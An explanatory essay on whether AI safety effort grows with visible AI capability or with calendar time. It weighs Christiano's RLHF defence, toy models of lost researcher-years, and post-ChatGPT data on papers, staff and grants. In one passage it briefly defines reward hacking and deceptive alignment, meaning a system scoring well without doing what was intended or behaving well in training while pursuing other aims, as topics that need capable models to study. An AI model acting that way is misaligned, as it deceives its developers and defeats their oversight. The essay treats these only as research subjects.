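# Does AI Safety Effort Follow Visible Capability or Calendar Time?

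## What is the claim that safety effort follows visible capability?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including harm that could result if people lost control of very capable systems. It covers technical research, especially on *alignment* (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), tests for dangerous abilities, and the rules that companies and governments adopt. *Safety effort* means the people, money and policy attention devoted to this work in a given period.

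Far less effort has gone into AI safety than into making AI more capable. In August 2022 Jacob Hilton, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that its research staff consisted of roughly 100 people working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. The following spring Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that there were about 300 technical alignment researchers and 100,000 researchers in machine-learning capabilities, according to *Summaries of top forum posts 27th March to 16th April*, a digest of Effective Altruism Forum posts. Both counts are rough, but with so few people working on safety, the amount of time they have matters a great deal.

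*AI timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach some very high level of ability, usually stated as probabilities. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. *Acceleration* means any change that makes a given level of AI capability arrive earlier than it otherwise would, such as a better training method, a wave of investment, or a product that sets off a race between companies.

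Arguments about acceleration often cite three OpenAI releases. GPT-3, a language model (a system that learns to predict text), came out in 2020 and was used mostly by developers. ChatGPT, a free chatbot that anyone could use in a browser, followed in November 2022, and GPT-4 in March 2023. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Christiano thought ChatGPT impressed people so much because they had badly underrated earlier language models, including GPT-3. If he was right, much of the shock came from people noticing abilities that already existed. *Capability salience*, which changed quickly that winter, is how capable AI appears to researchers, funders, officials and the public. It can differ from how capable AI is.

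### Two views of a lost year

Most people who want AI to slow down assume that each year of delay gives society another year to prepare. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of six people behind a 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay "gives society more time to prepare". By the same reasoning, if AI arrives a year sooner, society loses a year of preparation.

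People prepare far more in some years than in others, and there are two rival accounts of why. The *salience claim* is that the rate of safety effort depends on capability salience, so people join the field, donate and legislate mostly when AI looks powerful. The *calendar claim* is that the rate depends on how many years the field has had to grow, because researchers train students who later train their own, funders learn whom to trust, and government offices take years to set up even when ministers are alarmed.

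Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away, and the safety field will grow from ten researchers in the first year to a thousand in the last. Then something makes dangerous AI arrive a year early. On the calendar claim, the field gets only nine years of growth and loses the year with a thousand researchers. On the salience claim, the same sequence of increasingly impressive systems still comes before the dangerous one and draws in the same people, so the field still reaches a thousand researchers and loses only a year with ten.

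So both sides can agree that a year has been lost but disagree about which one. The year-for-year count falls between their positions because it treats the lost year as average.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a scenario in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027. Forethought expects that the world would then look much as it does today, with limited AI adoption outside the software industry, no major US government investment in safety research, and no binding international agreement on transformative AI. This is what someone who thinks safety effort follows calendar time fears, that institutions will run out of time. Someone who believes the salience claim would have to argue that the precursors to such systems would be so conspicuous that governments would move faster than they do now. They might, depending on the *response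 lag*, the time between a visible capability jump and the safety effort it prompts. If the lag is longer than the gap between the alarming system and the dangerous one, the effort arrives too late.

### The argument in four premises

Stated carefully, the argument from the salience claim to the cost of acceleration runs like this:

1. Safety effort responds to how capable AI visibly is.
2. Acceleration brings that visibility forward.
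3. The time lost is therefore early time, when people were doing little safety work.
4. The effort that comes forward is worth about as much as the effort it replaces.

The conclusion is only that acceleration does less harm than a year-for-year count suggests. Someone can accept this and still think acceleration is bad, because it would still do some harm.

Premise 1 is the salience claim, an empirical claim that data on hiring, grants and legislation can help test. The winter after ChatGPT's release is the obvious period to examine, but the release was a jump in publicity at least as much as in ability.

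Premise 2 does not always hold. A company can accelerate AI without showing anyone, either by training a much stronger system and keeping it in-house or by keeping an algorithmic improvement secret. Dangerous AI then comes sooner while funders and officials see only what they would have seen anyway, so the argument gives no reason to discount the harm of the acceleration. The argument works best when the acceleration comes from a public product that makes existing abilities obvious.

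The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and the "therefore" in it is too quick. The lost time is early time only if the acceleration is an *early shift*, which skips time at low capability and leaves the later pace unchanged. The ten-year example above assumed an early shift without saying so. If the acceleration is a *uniform speed-up*, which shortens the time spent at every level of capability by the same proportion, the field loses some of its busiest years as well as some of its quiet ones. The size of the effect has to be calculated, but the argument gets weaker as more of the speed-up falls late.

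Premise 4 is that safety effort moved earlier is as good as the effort it replaces. This would hold if a thousand newly alarmed people could do in 2023 what they would otherwise have done in 2024. But some research may take years because each step depends on the one before, and adding people can't speed that up. A small field's slow early years could also be worth more than their headcount suggests, if that is when someone works out which questions to ask.

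### Where the argument comes from

The argument's best-known source is a January 2023 post in which Christiano defended his work from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they rate highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which came out about two months before the post. Critics within the safety community argued that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems.

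Christiano mainly replied that RLHF mattered less to the business than people supposed, and that others would soon have developed it anyway. He also wrote that avoiding RLHF would have let people go on underestimating AI and then left them to correct the mistake abruptly. He called it a key background view that most of the safety work that ends up mattering will happen late, once researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous. In total, he thought, such effects "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing AI down by not doing RLHF.

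He stated the argument most briefly in a footnote he added long after publication. He guessed "wildly" that his work in those years had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and shortened timelines by perhaps a few days. He thought that bringing a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week did no major harm and was plausibly a benefit, because so little was being done each week in 2018 to reduce risk.

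Christiano's footnote is only about one week, which fits within a quiet period. Moving the wakeup by three years would use up the quiet period and cut into years when people were doing real work. The small amount of safety work in 2018 also doesn't favour the salience claim over the calendar claim, since a young field would be small under either. To tell the two claims apart, we would need to know whether the people who took up safety work in 2023 did so because of ChatGPT or would have arrived that year regardless. Christiano assumes it was because of ChatGPT when he counts the lost week as a week of work at the 2018 level.

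Christiano had made a related case earlier, in a comment under Hilton's post on OpenAI. He reported that many people at the company expected far less useful alignment progress than their critics did if AI progress slowed so far ahead of powerful AI. He guessed that slower AI progress five years earlier would have allowed some extra direct work by the safety community, but that this was worth less than the benefit of building AI while it was still expensive, which slows later progress. When a reader asked whether this meant that OpenAI's early work had been good on balance, Christiano said no, because it had other, larger downsides. The one he named was that the safety community had less time to grow.

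That is the calendar claim, or close to it, from the person who did most to spread the salience argument. He seems to have thought that losing early safety work mattered little but losing early growth mattered more. This position is coherent and more careful than the footnote alone would suggest. If growth compounds over the years, skipping a quiet year also loses some of the capacity that year would have built.

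The next month, Christiano stated premise 1 more plainly in the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a rebuttal by the AI safety company Conjecture. He wrote that safety investment and other kinds of adaptation "increase greatly as the risks become more immediate". The immediacy of the risks is a little different from how impressive AI looks. The two usually move together, but an impressive product might pose no danger, or a dangerous system might look unimpressive. In the same discussion, he estimated that speeding up AI capabilities by a month did about ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month did good. He expected the ratio to rise as the world adapted to AI, and thought it had been much lower in the past, when little useful preparation was happening. By this reasoning, acceleration does more harm when more useful preparation is under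 way.

### Two claims that people confuse with it

Along with the salience claim, Christiano held that safety work is more productive on stronger models and that early scaling uses up an overhang. Readers tend to treat the three as one claim. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several related reasons people give for thinking fast progress is better for safety. Fast progress now may make progress smoother overall, or may force it to be slower later. Safety work may go best just before the risky system exists, or be nearly useless long before then. Each of these could be true even if the number of safety researchers never changed.

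The productivity claim concerns the value of an hour of work. To study reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted, or deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim, researchers need models capable enough to do these things. Christiano guessed that most of the safety community's work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to catastrophe. If so, early work adds relatively little even when many people are doing it. The salience claim concerns how many hours people put in, so it can be tested by counting researchers, grants and laws, but those counts are almost no help in measuring productivity. The productivity claim could also hold without the salience claim, since a fixed group of 300 researchers could find each year more fruitful than the last even if ChatGPT drew no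 one new into the field.

*Slowing AI*, a series of posts on how to delay dangerous systems, makes a similar point under the heading "Time is more valuable near the end". Part of the reasoning is that a leading lab that uses up its lead over competitors on a pause today can't use it to pause later, when the systems are more dangerous. This is a reason to save delay for later whether or not anyone outside the lab is paying attention.

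An *overhang* is unused potential, such as spare computing power or unnoticed abilities, that allows sudden progress later. Christiano described the hardware overhang argument as common at OpenAI in its early days. If developers build advanced AI late and cheaply, they have a lot of spare hardware to use on it, and capability can jump. He thought a world in which the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion was significantly better than one in which they cost $1 billion, because spending that is already high has less room to rise quickly. On this view, scaling early makes the last stage of AI development slower and less abrupt. The argument is only about the pace of AI, so it would be some reason for comfort even if all safety work stopped.

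Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) disputes this last claim. It denies that there is any clear line between using up an overhang and discovering new capabilities, so people who do the first are also doing the second. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture held that a small circle of hobbyists knew the trick for years, that labs began training models to use it once it became public, and that the delay had slowed progress drastically. Christiano answered that the technique spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that any delay had almost no effect on timelines. He is probably right about that example, given how natural it is to have a model show its working on a maths problem. The general objection still stands, though, and somewhat weakens the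 idea that closing overhangs has no downside. It weakens the salience claim much less, because that claim's defenders already grant that AI arrives sooner and dispute only how valuable the lost time was.

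## How much would acceleration cost if the claim were true?

The simplest way to measure the effect of losing a year is by how much it reduces total safety work, which is the safety effort of each year added up until dangerous AI arrives. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about how quickly donors should spend, builds a toy model on a sum like this. In the model, making AI safe takes some unknown amount of research, and everyone dies if less than that is finished by the arrival date. A dollar of research in the first decade counts as much as a dollar in the last. That assumption is too simple, but it makes the arithmetic easier to start with.

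### Adding up by year or by capability

On the calendar claim, effort is a function of time, g(t). If dangerous AI arrives at the end of year T, total safety work is

W = g(1) + g(2) + … + g(T)

If superintelligence arrives a year sooner, the sum loses its last term, g(T), regardless of what sped AI up or which stage of development went faster. McAleese (2022) reasons this way about the benefit of delaying superintelligence in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*

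On the salience claim, effort is a function of capability, f(C), where C is how capable AI looks. (Assume for now that AI looks as capable as it is.) Effort stays the same for as long as AI stays at a given level, so we can group the time by level:

W = the sum, over all levels, of f(C) × τ(C)

τ(C) is how long AI spends at capability level C. If capability rises smoothly, the sum becomes the integral ∫ f(C) τ(C) dC. Each year that acceleration removes from level C reduces this total by f(C), so the loss is larger at levels where f(C) is higher.

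Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes the same switch from months to capability levels to add up the risk of catastrophe. Gan divides that risk into a part that builds up every month a system of a given capability exists and a part that comes with each step up in capability, however fast the step. Safety effort may divide in a similar way. If a company runs a fixed set of tests on each new model, faster progress doesn't reduce that work, provided the company still has time to run the tests. But the salience claim is mostly about people who work month after month, and faster progress does leave them less time.

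### A worked example

In this invented example, AI passes through five levels of capability, each lasting a year, before it becomes dangerous. Safety effort at the five levels is 100, 130, 170, 220 and 290 researcher-years, for a total of 910. Because each level lasts one year, these figures fit both the claim that effort follows visible capability and the claim that it follows calendar time. The two claims imply different amounts of effort only when the pace of AI changes.

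If dangerous AI arrives after four years instead of five, the calendar claim implies that the field loses the fifth year of effort, which is 290 researcher-years, or 32% of the total. On the salience claim with an early shift, AI starts at the second level and passes through the rest at the old pace, so the field loses only the 100 researcher-years of the first level, or 11%. With a uniform speed-up, each level lasts four-fifths of a year, so the field loses a fifth of the work at every level, for a total of 182 researcher-years, or 20%.

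182 is also the average year's total (910 divided by five). So when the speed-up is uniform, the salience claim gives the same year-for-year count that its defenders wanted to correct. They can still say that the loss is smaller than under the calendar claim.

Even if the salience claim is true, acceleration can cause the full calendar loss. If the missing year comes out of the fifth level, perhaps because AI systems start doing AI research and speed through the last stage, the field loses 290. Under the salience claim, the loss is small only if the missing time comes from the low levels.

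The discount also shrinks as the acceleration gets bigger, because the quiet years run out:

| Years lost | Calendar claim | Salience claim, early shift | Salience claim, uniform speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 (32%) | 100 (11%) | 182 (20%) |
| 2 | 510 (56%) | 230 (25%) | 364 (40%) |
| 3 | 680 (75%) | 400 (44%) | 546 (60%) |

For one lost year, the calendar loss is nearly three times the early-shift loss. For three lost years it is 1.7 times.

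The Forum post's toy model converts lost work into risk. Suppose 910 researcher-years has a 50% chance of being enough, and the true requirement could easily be nearly three times larger or smaller (a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1). The chance of having done enough then falls to 45% after the early shift, 41% after the uniform speed-up and 35% under the calendar claim. A wider or narrower spread would change these numbers but not their order.

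### A jump or faster growth

Whether a real event is an early shift or a uniform speed-up depends on how it affects the rate of progress. Suppose capability grows exponentially at a rate k. A one-off discovery that moves AI from one level to a higher one is an early shift, because it removes the time between those levels but leaves k unchanged, so every later level lasts as long as it would have. An event that raises k by a quarter is the uniform speed-up in the example, because AI then gets through every level in four-fifths of the time.

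In the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, commenters disputed a graph by Conjecture in which a slight early push up the exponential brought lethal AI much sooner. One replied that the "small" push equalled a third to a half of all the progress left before catastrophe. The same commenter said that compounding adds nothing on a pure exponential, so a discovery shortens timelines by however long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. Another suggested sliding the curve sideways, so that a small shift early leads to an equally small shift later.

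The critics were right about the graph, but Conjecture's best answer was about money. It imagined a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment in AI capabilities, which compounds at 20% a year to about $12 billion after ten years. If the extra money makes the whole field grow faster, then k has gone up, and the one-off jump has become partly a uniform speed-up. ChatGPT probably caused some of both a one-off jump and a uniform speed-up. If the salience claim is true, that would put its cost between 100 and 182 for each year that it brought dangerous AI forward.

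### When only some of the effort responds

Few people think that safety effort follows only the calendar or only capability. Let a be the share of effort that follows the calendar, and let the rest follow capability. After an early shift of one year, the loss is

290a + 100(1 − a)

When a is one half, the field loses 195 researcher-years, or 21%, which is more than the 182 in an average year. The two are equal when a is about 0.43, so an early shift loses less than the year-for-year count only if more than about 57% of safety effort responds to capability. People who doubt the argument therefore only have to show that factors such as the number of students in training and the speed at which institutions grow account for at least about 43% of safety effort. This threshold is only an illustration, because it would change if effort rose more steeply over the five levels.

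A response lag pushes the loss in the same direction. Suppose people react to AI as it was a year ago. When AI skips the first level, effort in the following year still reflects the world before the jump, and the field loses the 130 of work that the first level would have prompted a year later. The loss is 170 with a two-year lag, 220 with three years, and 290 with four. The last figure is the same as if effort followed calendar time, so if people respond slowly enough, the salience claim can be entirely true without changing the loss.

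### Christiano's half-year

In his reply to Conjecture, Christiano called it "a really strong bet" that faster AI progress now leads to slower progress later. He thought the open questions were how large this effect is and how valuable time now is compared with time later. So far, though, the later pace has either stayed the same or sped up.

He thought it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring the timeline forward by only half a year. Progress also depends on growing investment, better computing hardware, people training in the field, and companies building products. Impressive AI can speed these up, but by less than a year, because they take time. Elsewhere in the discussion, he estimated that capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of everything that shortens timelines.

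If the world loses a year now and gets half a year back later, the trade breaks even when later years are worth twice as much as present ones. In general, it breaks even when the fraction of a year regained, multiplied by the value of a later year relative to a present one, equals one.

In the example, AI skips the first level, which loses 100 researcher-years of safety work, and then spends eighteen months at the fifth level instead of twelve, which adds 145. Dangerous AI arrives after four and a half years, by which time the field has done 955 researcher-years of work, a net gain of 45. If effort followed calendar time instead, the same change would lose 145 researcher-years, half of the final year's work.

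The gain depends a lot on the level at which the half-year comes back. At the fourth level it is worth 110, for a net gain of only 10. At the third it is worth 85, and the field loses 15. Spread evenly over the four remaining levels, it is worth 101, so the field almost exactly breaks even. If AI skips the third level instead of the first, the field loses 170 and gets back at most 145. So a trade that helps in a quiet period stops helping once the field is busy, which fits Christiano's view that faster progress had already turned from helpful to harmful by 2023.

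As an extreme version of the trade, one commenter imagined a button that instantly completes half of all remaining capabilities research, then freezes progress for as long as that research would have taken. In the example, pressing it at the start would put AI halfway through the third level and hold it there for two and a half years. Dangerous AI would still arrive on the original date, but total safety work would rise from 910 to 1,020. The commenter argued that real cases are rarely this favorable. Using up an overhang early is obviously good only if someone would almost certainly have used it up anyway and the impressive results don't lead anyone to invest more.

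### Does the lost time come back?

Christiano offered the half-year figure as a guess. The only data in the discussion came in a reply from someone at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The commenter's best guess was that Christiano was right, but the group had preliminary, unpublished work that gave reason for caution.

The group had compared two crude models of technological progress. In one, progress follows an underlying trend that depends only on time, and each new system lands somewhat above or below it. An unusually good system is partly luck, and little further progress follows until the trend catches up. Christiano's half-year figure depends on something close to this model. In the other model there is no trend. Advances come at random times and in random sizes, and a large one leaves the field permanently further ahead. The group looked at data on AI and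 other technologies, and the person who replied concluded that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the proportional rate of progress afterwards.

If that is correct, no time comes back, and the net gain of 45 in the example becomes a loss of 100. But a jump that leaves the later pace unchanged is an early shift, so the finding that undermines Christiano's bonus also supports premise 3, which says that acceleration removes early time. The finding does not reinstate the calendar loss of 290.

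The finding is weak in any case. The replier said the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and that nobody had done rigorous statistics on it. The wording is also confusing. Just before the conclusion is a statement that there was no evidence that the size of an advance was independent of the time since the last one, which seems to point the other way. Most of the trends were close to exponential, so they provide little evidence about a technology that is nearing its limits. The replier favoured a third model, in which a field has a limited pool of possible advances and each one found leaves fewer to find. That is nearer to Christiano's view, but the group hadn't tried to fit it because progress in its data wasn't slowing down.

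*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives some theoretical support for a partial return. It models competing labs in the final stretch before AI surpasses human scientists. A lab that uses half of its computing power for capabilities research finishes this stretch in 18 months. If it cuts that share to a quarter, it takes 22.1 months, far less than double. The slower lab owns more chips when it reaches the later stages, which makes up for much of the lost time. By the same reasoning, a lab that does more research early gains less time than one might expect.

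Gan gets this result by assuming that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. That assumption is reasonable for a single lab changing its budget, but much less safe for something like ChatGPT, which may have persuaded investors to buy more chips. The more investment speeds up in response to visible capability, the less of the year is recovered.

People could also choose to recover the lost time. Bostrom (2026) concludes that for many settings of his models the best strategy is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as able as humans across the board, and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. In the example, this means moving quickly through the low levels and spending extra time at the top. Bostrom has a reason to hurry that is unrelated to safety work. He takes a person-affecting stance, which gives weight to the interests of people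 who exist now, and they could die of other causes if AI comes late. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### What a researcher-year is worth

These sums all treat every researcher-year as equally valuable. To drop that assumption, let v(C) be the value of a unit of effort when AI is at level C. The total value of safety work is then the sum over levels of v(C) × f(C) × τ(C). Value and effort appear only as a product, so raising either by the same proportion has the same effect on the total.

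Suppose the field never grows, and 182 people work at every capability level. The salience claim is then false, because effort doesn't respond to capability, and losing any one year loses 182 researcher-years, or 20% of the total. But if each person's work becomes more valuable as AI improves, in the ratio 1, 1.3, 1.7, 2.2, 2.9, skipping the first level loses 11% of the total value, the same as under the salience claim. Early acceleration could therefore lose little safety work even if the salience claim is false. If effort and value both rise in these proportions, the loss falls to 5%.

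The loss from early acceleration also depends on how valuable early work is. In the growing field, an early shift loses 100 of 910 researcher-years. Work at the first level might be worth more per person than later work because it settles which questions to ask. If it is worth twice as much, the early shift loses 20% of the total value, no better than a uniform speed-up. If it is worth three times as much, the loss is 27%. If it is worth a tenth as much, which is roughly Christiano's guess for early work, the loss is about 1%.

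There are good reasons to think some early work is worth little. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, say that safety work done too far ahead suffers from nearsightedness, because nobody yet knows what form AI will take. But early work that holds up protects against every later system, while a last-minute discovery protects against only the last few. A plain sum of safety work leaves out this advantage.

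Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* can weigh these against each other because it separates how much computing power a lab gives to safety research from how much that research achieves at each level of capability. In Gan's scenario, the final stretch of AI development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The lab may pause for a year and move its capabilities computing to safety research, and only the starting date of the pause varies. If safety research is equally productive throughout, pausing at the start is best and cuts the risk to 15%. Pausing at the start is still best if the research becomes three times as productive by the end.

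Waiting lowers the risk noticeably only when Gan adds a second condition, that half of what the lab learns early becomes obsolete by the end. Then the best pause starts in the tenth month and leaves a 27% risk, against 30% for pausing immediately. So a threefold rise in productivity isn't enough in this scenario to make later time more valuable, which weakens the case for inferring Christiano's "twice as good" directly from the productivity of late research. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose most of the other settings for illustration, so the percentages mean little outside the model. The scenario also starts with AI that can already automate software engineering, much later than the quiet years Christiano was willing to give up.

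## Did safety research and its funding jump after ChatGPT?

AI has become more capable almost every year since the safety field began, so we would expect safety effort to grow steadily whether it follows visible capability or calendar time. We therefore can't tell from steady growth alone which one it follows.

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 comes close to a real test, because it made AI look far more capable to the public without giving the field any extra years. If safety effort follows visible capability, it should have risen above its earlier path after some delay, whereas if it follows calendar time, it should have stayed on that path. Comparing different kinds of work also helps. If policy groups multiplied after ChatGPT while research groups carried on as before, elapsed time can't be the whole explanation.

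### Safety papers at the main conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their most important work at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2026 a small team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that these conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The four classes were AI safety (work on advanced AI and misalignment), truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers in the AI safety class.

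| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS yet) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Authors submit papers months before a conference, so the 2023 row is mostly too early to show a response. Submissions for ICLR 2023 closed in late September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. ICML 2023 closed eight weeks after the release, and NeurIPS 2023 closed in mid-May. A team that changed its plans in December could just about have run new experiments and written them up in time for NeurIPS. In 2024, the first year when all three deadlines fell well after the release, the share nearly tripled.

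Safety's share of accepted papers grew by about 42% a year from 2019 to 2022 and again from 2024 to 2026, although the first figure is uncertain because only nine safety papers were accepted in 2019. At that rate, the share would have roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, from 1.0% to about 1.9%, but it more than quadrupled. It seems to have jumped once, to about twice its expected level, and then returned to its earlier growth rate.

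By this estimate, slightly over half of the safety papers in 2024 were above the old trend. In the five-level example, an early shift lost less than an average year only if more than about 57% of effort responded to capability. That threshold came from invented numbers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the argument is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

It is harder to tell what drives the 42% annual growth. It could depend on calendar time, with each cohort of researchers training the next. In that case, a field that loses a year ends up about 30% smaller than it would have been, with or without a boost from ChatGPT. If the growth is instead a response to a steady run of better models, the field loses much less. The 2024 jump can't settle this because it only shows what happened when AI's visibility changed suddenly.

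The team checked each paper's author affiliations and acknowledgments against a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to at least one of them. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could get had such a link, or 16%. Most of the growth therefore came from outside the established safety community.

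This is probably the best evidence for the salience claim in the conference data. If the field grew mainly because its researchers trained students and its funders learned whom to trust, most new papers should have had some connection to those researchers and funders. A large influx of people without those connections looks more like a reaction to an outside event. The team thinks its check missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which is far too few to matter here. A bigger worry is that the list might omit a professor who took up safety in 2018 and has trained students ever since.

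The conferences also show only part of the field, because much safety work comes out as preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts. The team found only nine accepted papers on control, which means preventing an AI system from doing damage even if it is misaligned, though several safety organisations specialise in it. The count reflects mainstream machine learning's interest in safety better than it reflects the size of the field.

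### A broader count of articles

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, uses a much wider definition of safety that includes subjects such as algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning. It trained a model to find safety articles in a database of hundreds of millions of publications. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found that yearly output grew 315% between 2017 and 2022, or 33% a year. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports this as a rise from around 1,800 articles a year to over 7,000. Nearly all of the growth came before ChatGPT could have had any effect.

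With another year of data, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported an "especially big jump" in 2023 and growth of 312% between 2018 and 2023. These two findings seem hard to reconcile. Moving the five-year window forward replaces 2018's growth with 2023's, so the total should stay about the same only if the field grew equally fast in both years. In that case, the 2023 jump would be large but not unprecedented.

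The running totals imply a much larger increase. ETO counted about 30,000 articles for 2017–2022 and about 45,000 for 2018–2023, which would put 2023 alone at nearly 17,000, more than double the year before. But the database must have changed between the two editions, because the share of articles with American authors fell from 40% to 30%. The periods share five of their six years, so new articles from a single year could hardly cause such a fall. ETO is probably right that there was a jump, but its size is unclear.

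The most recent edition, ETO's *AI safety*, gives growth by country for 2019–2024. American output rose 66%, the smallest increase among the ten leading countries, while China's rose 365% and India's 1,481%. People in all these countries had heard of ChatGPT, so its fame can't explain why American output grew so much more slowly. The general growth of Chinese and Indian science explains the pattern better. Because the definition is so wide, the totals may mostly reflect how much computer science each country publishes.

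### People and organisations

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) he put the figures at about 600 and 500. If both estimates are right, technical staff doubled and non-technical staff grew fivefold in three years.

McAleese's earlier model, from before ChatGPT, predicted 484 technical safety staff for 2025, and his new count was 604. The salience claim would explain the extra 120 people, but counting errors could easily produce a gap that size. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what he called an intuitive guess. His table gives OpenAI 15 technical safety staff in 2025, half of Hilton's 2022 figure for alignment staff there. One reader thought Google DeepMind's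 safety team had more than 40 people, against 30 in the table. Another reader, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, put its technical staff at about 18, against 10 in the table.

McAleese also graphed staff numbers by year, but the graph can't show whether existing organisations hired more safety researchers after 2022, because he gave each one its present size for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind therefore counts as 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it had just started, and Anthropic as 40 in 2021. If Anthropic hired 30 of those people after ChatGPT, the graph would still count them from 2021. A reader who had been around in 2015 said the figure of about 50 for that year was too high and guessed 30 at most, and McAleese accepted the point.

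The same shortcut makes growth since 2022 look too slow. The method of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a total of 386 technical staff, rather than 300, for groups that existed in 2022, which lowers growth over the following three years from 100% to 56%. The true growth rate could be inside or outside that range.

The founding dates in McAleese's tables are more useful, because they don't depend on how many people work anywhere. Counting the entries for each year gives:

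| Year founded | Technical research groups | Policy and advocacy bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so almost all the groups founded that year must have started before it. On that basis, 23 technical groups started in the two years before ChatGPT and 25 in the two years after, which is not a jump. The earlier groups now employ 227 technical staff and the later ones 219, including 50 at the British government's AI Security Institute. The number of new policy and advocacy bodies rose from six to eighteen.

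These numbers are small, and some of the dates are misleading. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is listed as a new advocacy body in 2024, but it was founded in 2000 and later moved from research to advocacy. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, is listed under 2023 but began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center. Some groups that started in 2021 and soon folded are probably missing, which would make the earlier years look less active than they were. Still, correcting these problems is unlikely to close the gap between six and eighteen or reveal a surge of technical groups.

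The calendar claim explains the technical groups well, since their number was already growing and continued to grow at about the same rate. But defenders of the salience claim can reply that GPT-3, released in 2020, may have impressed researchers two years before ChatGPT impressed ministers and journalists, and that each group may have responded to the AI it had seen. *Timeline of AI safety* lists Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research among the organisations that started or took off in 2021. The founders of the first two came from OpenAI, which had built GPT-3.

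That is plausible, and it fits Christiano's view that most people badly underrated GPT-3. But it makes the salience claim harder to refute, because an impressive model came out shortly before almost every recent year. The claim is testable only if it specifies in advance who will notice which system and how long they will take to react.

### When the money moved

Technical safety grants from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, fell after ChatGPT, although donors might be expected to react faster than researchers, who take years to train. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

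*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted Open Philanthropy's published grants by type, usually from the grant's name alone. Excluding evaluations, which test what models can do, it found $62 million in grants in 2022, $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024. Funding for evaluations did not decline. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* describes roughly $25 million of spending in 2024 on better tests for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

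Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million for technical safety in 2024, so the main donor gave less to the field two years after ChatGPT than in the year it came out. Part of the drop is due to bookkeeping, because the donor often records a multi-year grant in the year it makes it, as it did in 2021 with $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. But the organisation wasn't short of money. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reported that its annual giving had nearly doubled over two years, to more than $750 million across all causes. In the 2025 letter, the CEO admits that the technical safety team had a "slow start".

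The bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, also makes the timing harder to interpret. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before ChatGPT came out. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had given about $32 million to AI safety between February and August of that year. That was about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the second-largest donor, gave to the field in all of 2023. The funding stopped immediately, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money.

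Donors could therefore have become much more interested in AI safety in early 2023 even though total funding fell. But the collapse doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy's own technical grants shrank, because it left more projects looking for a new funder.

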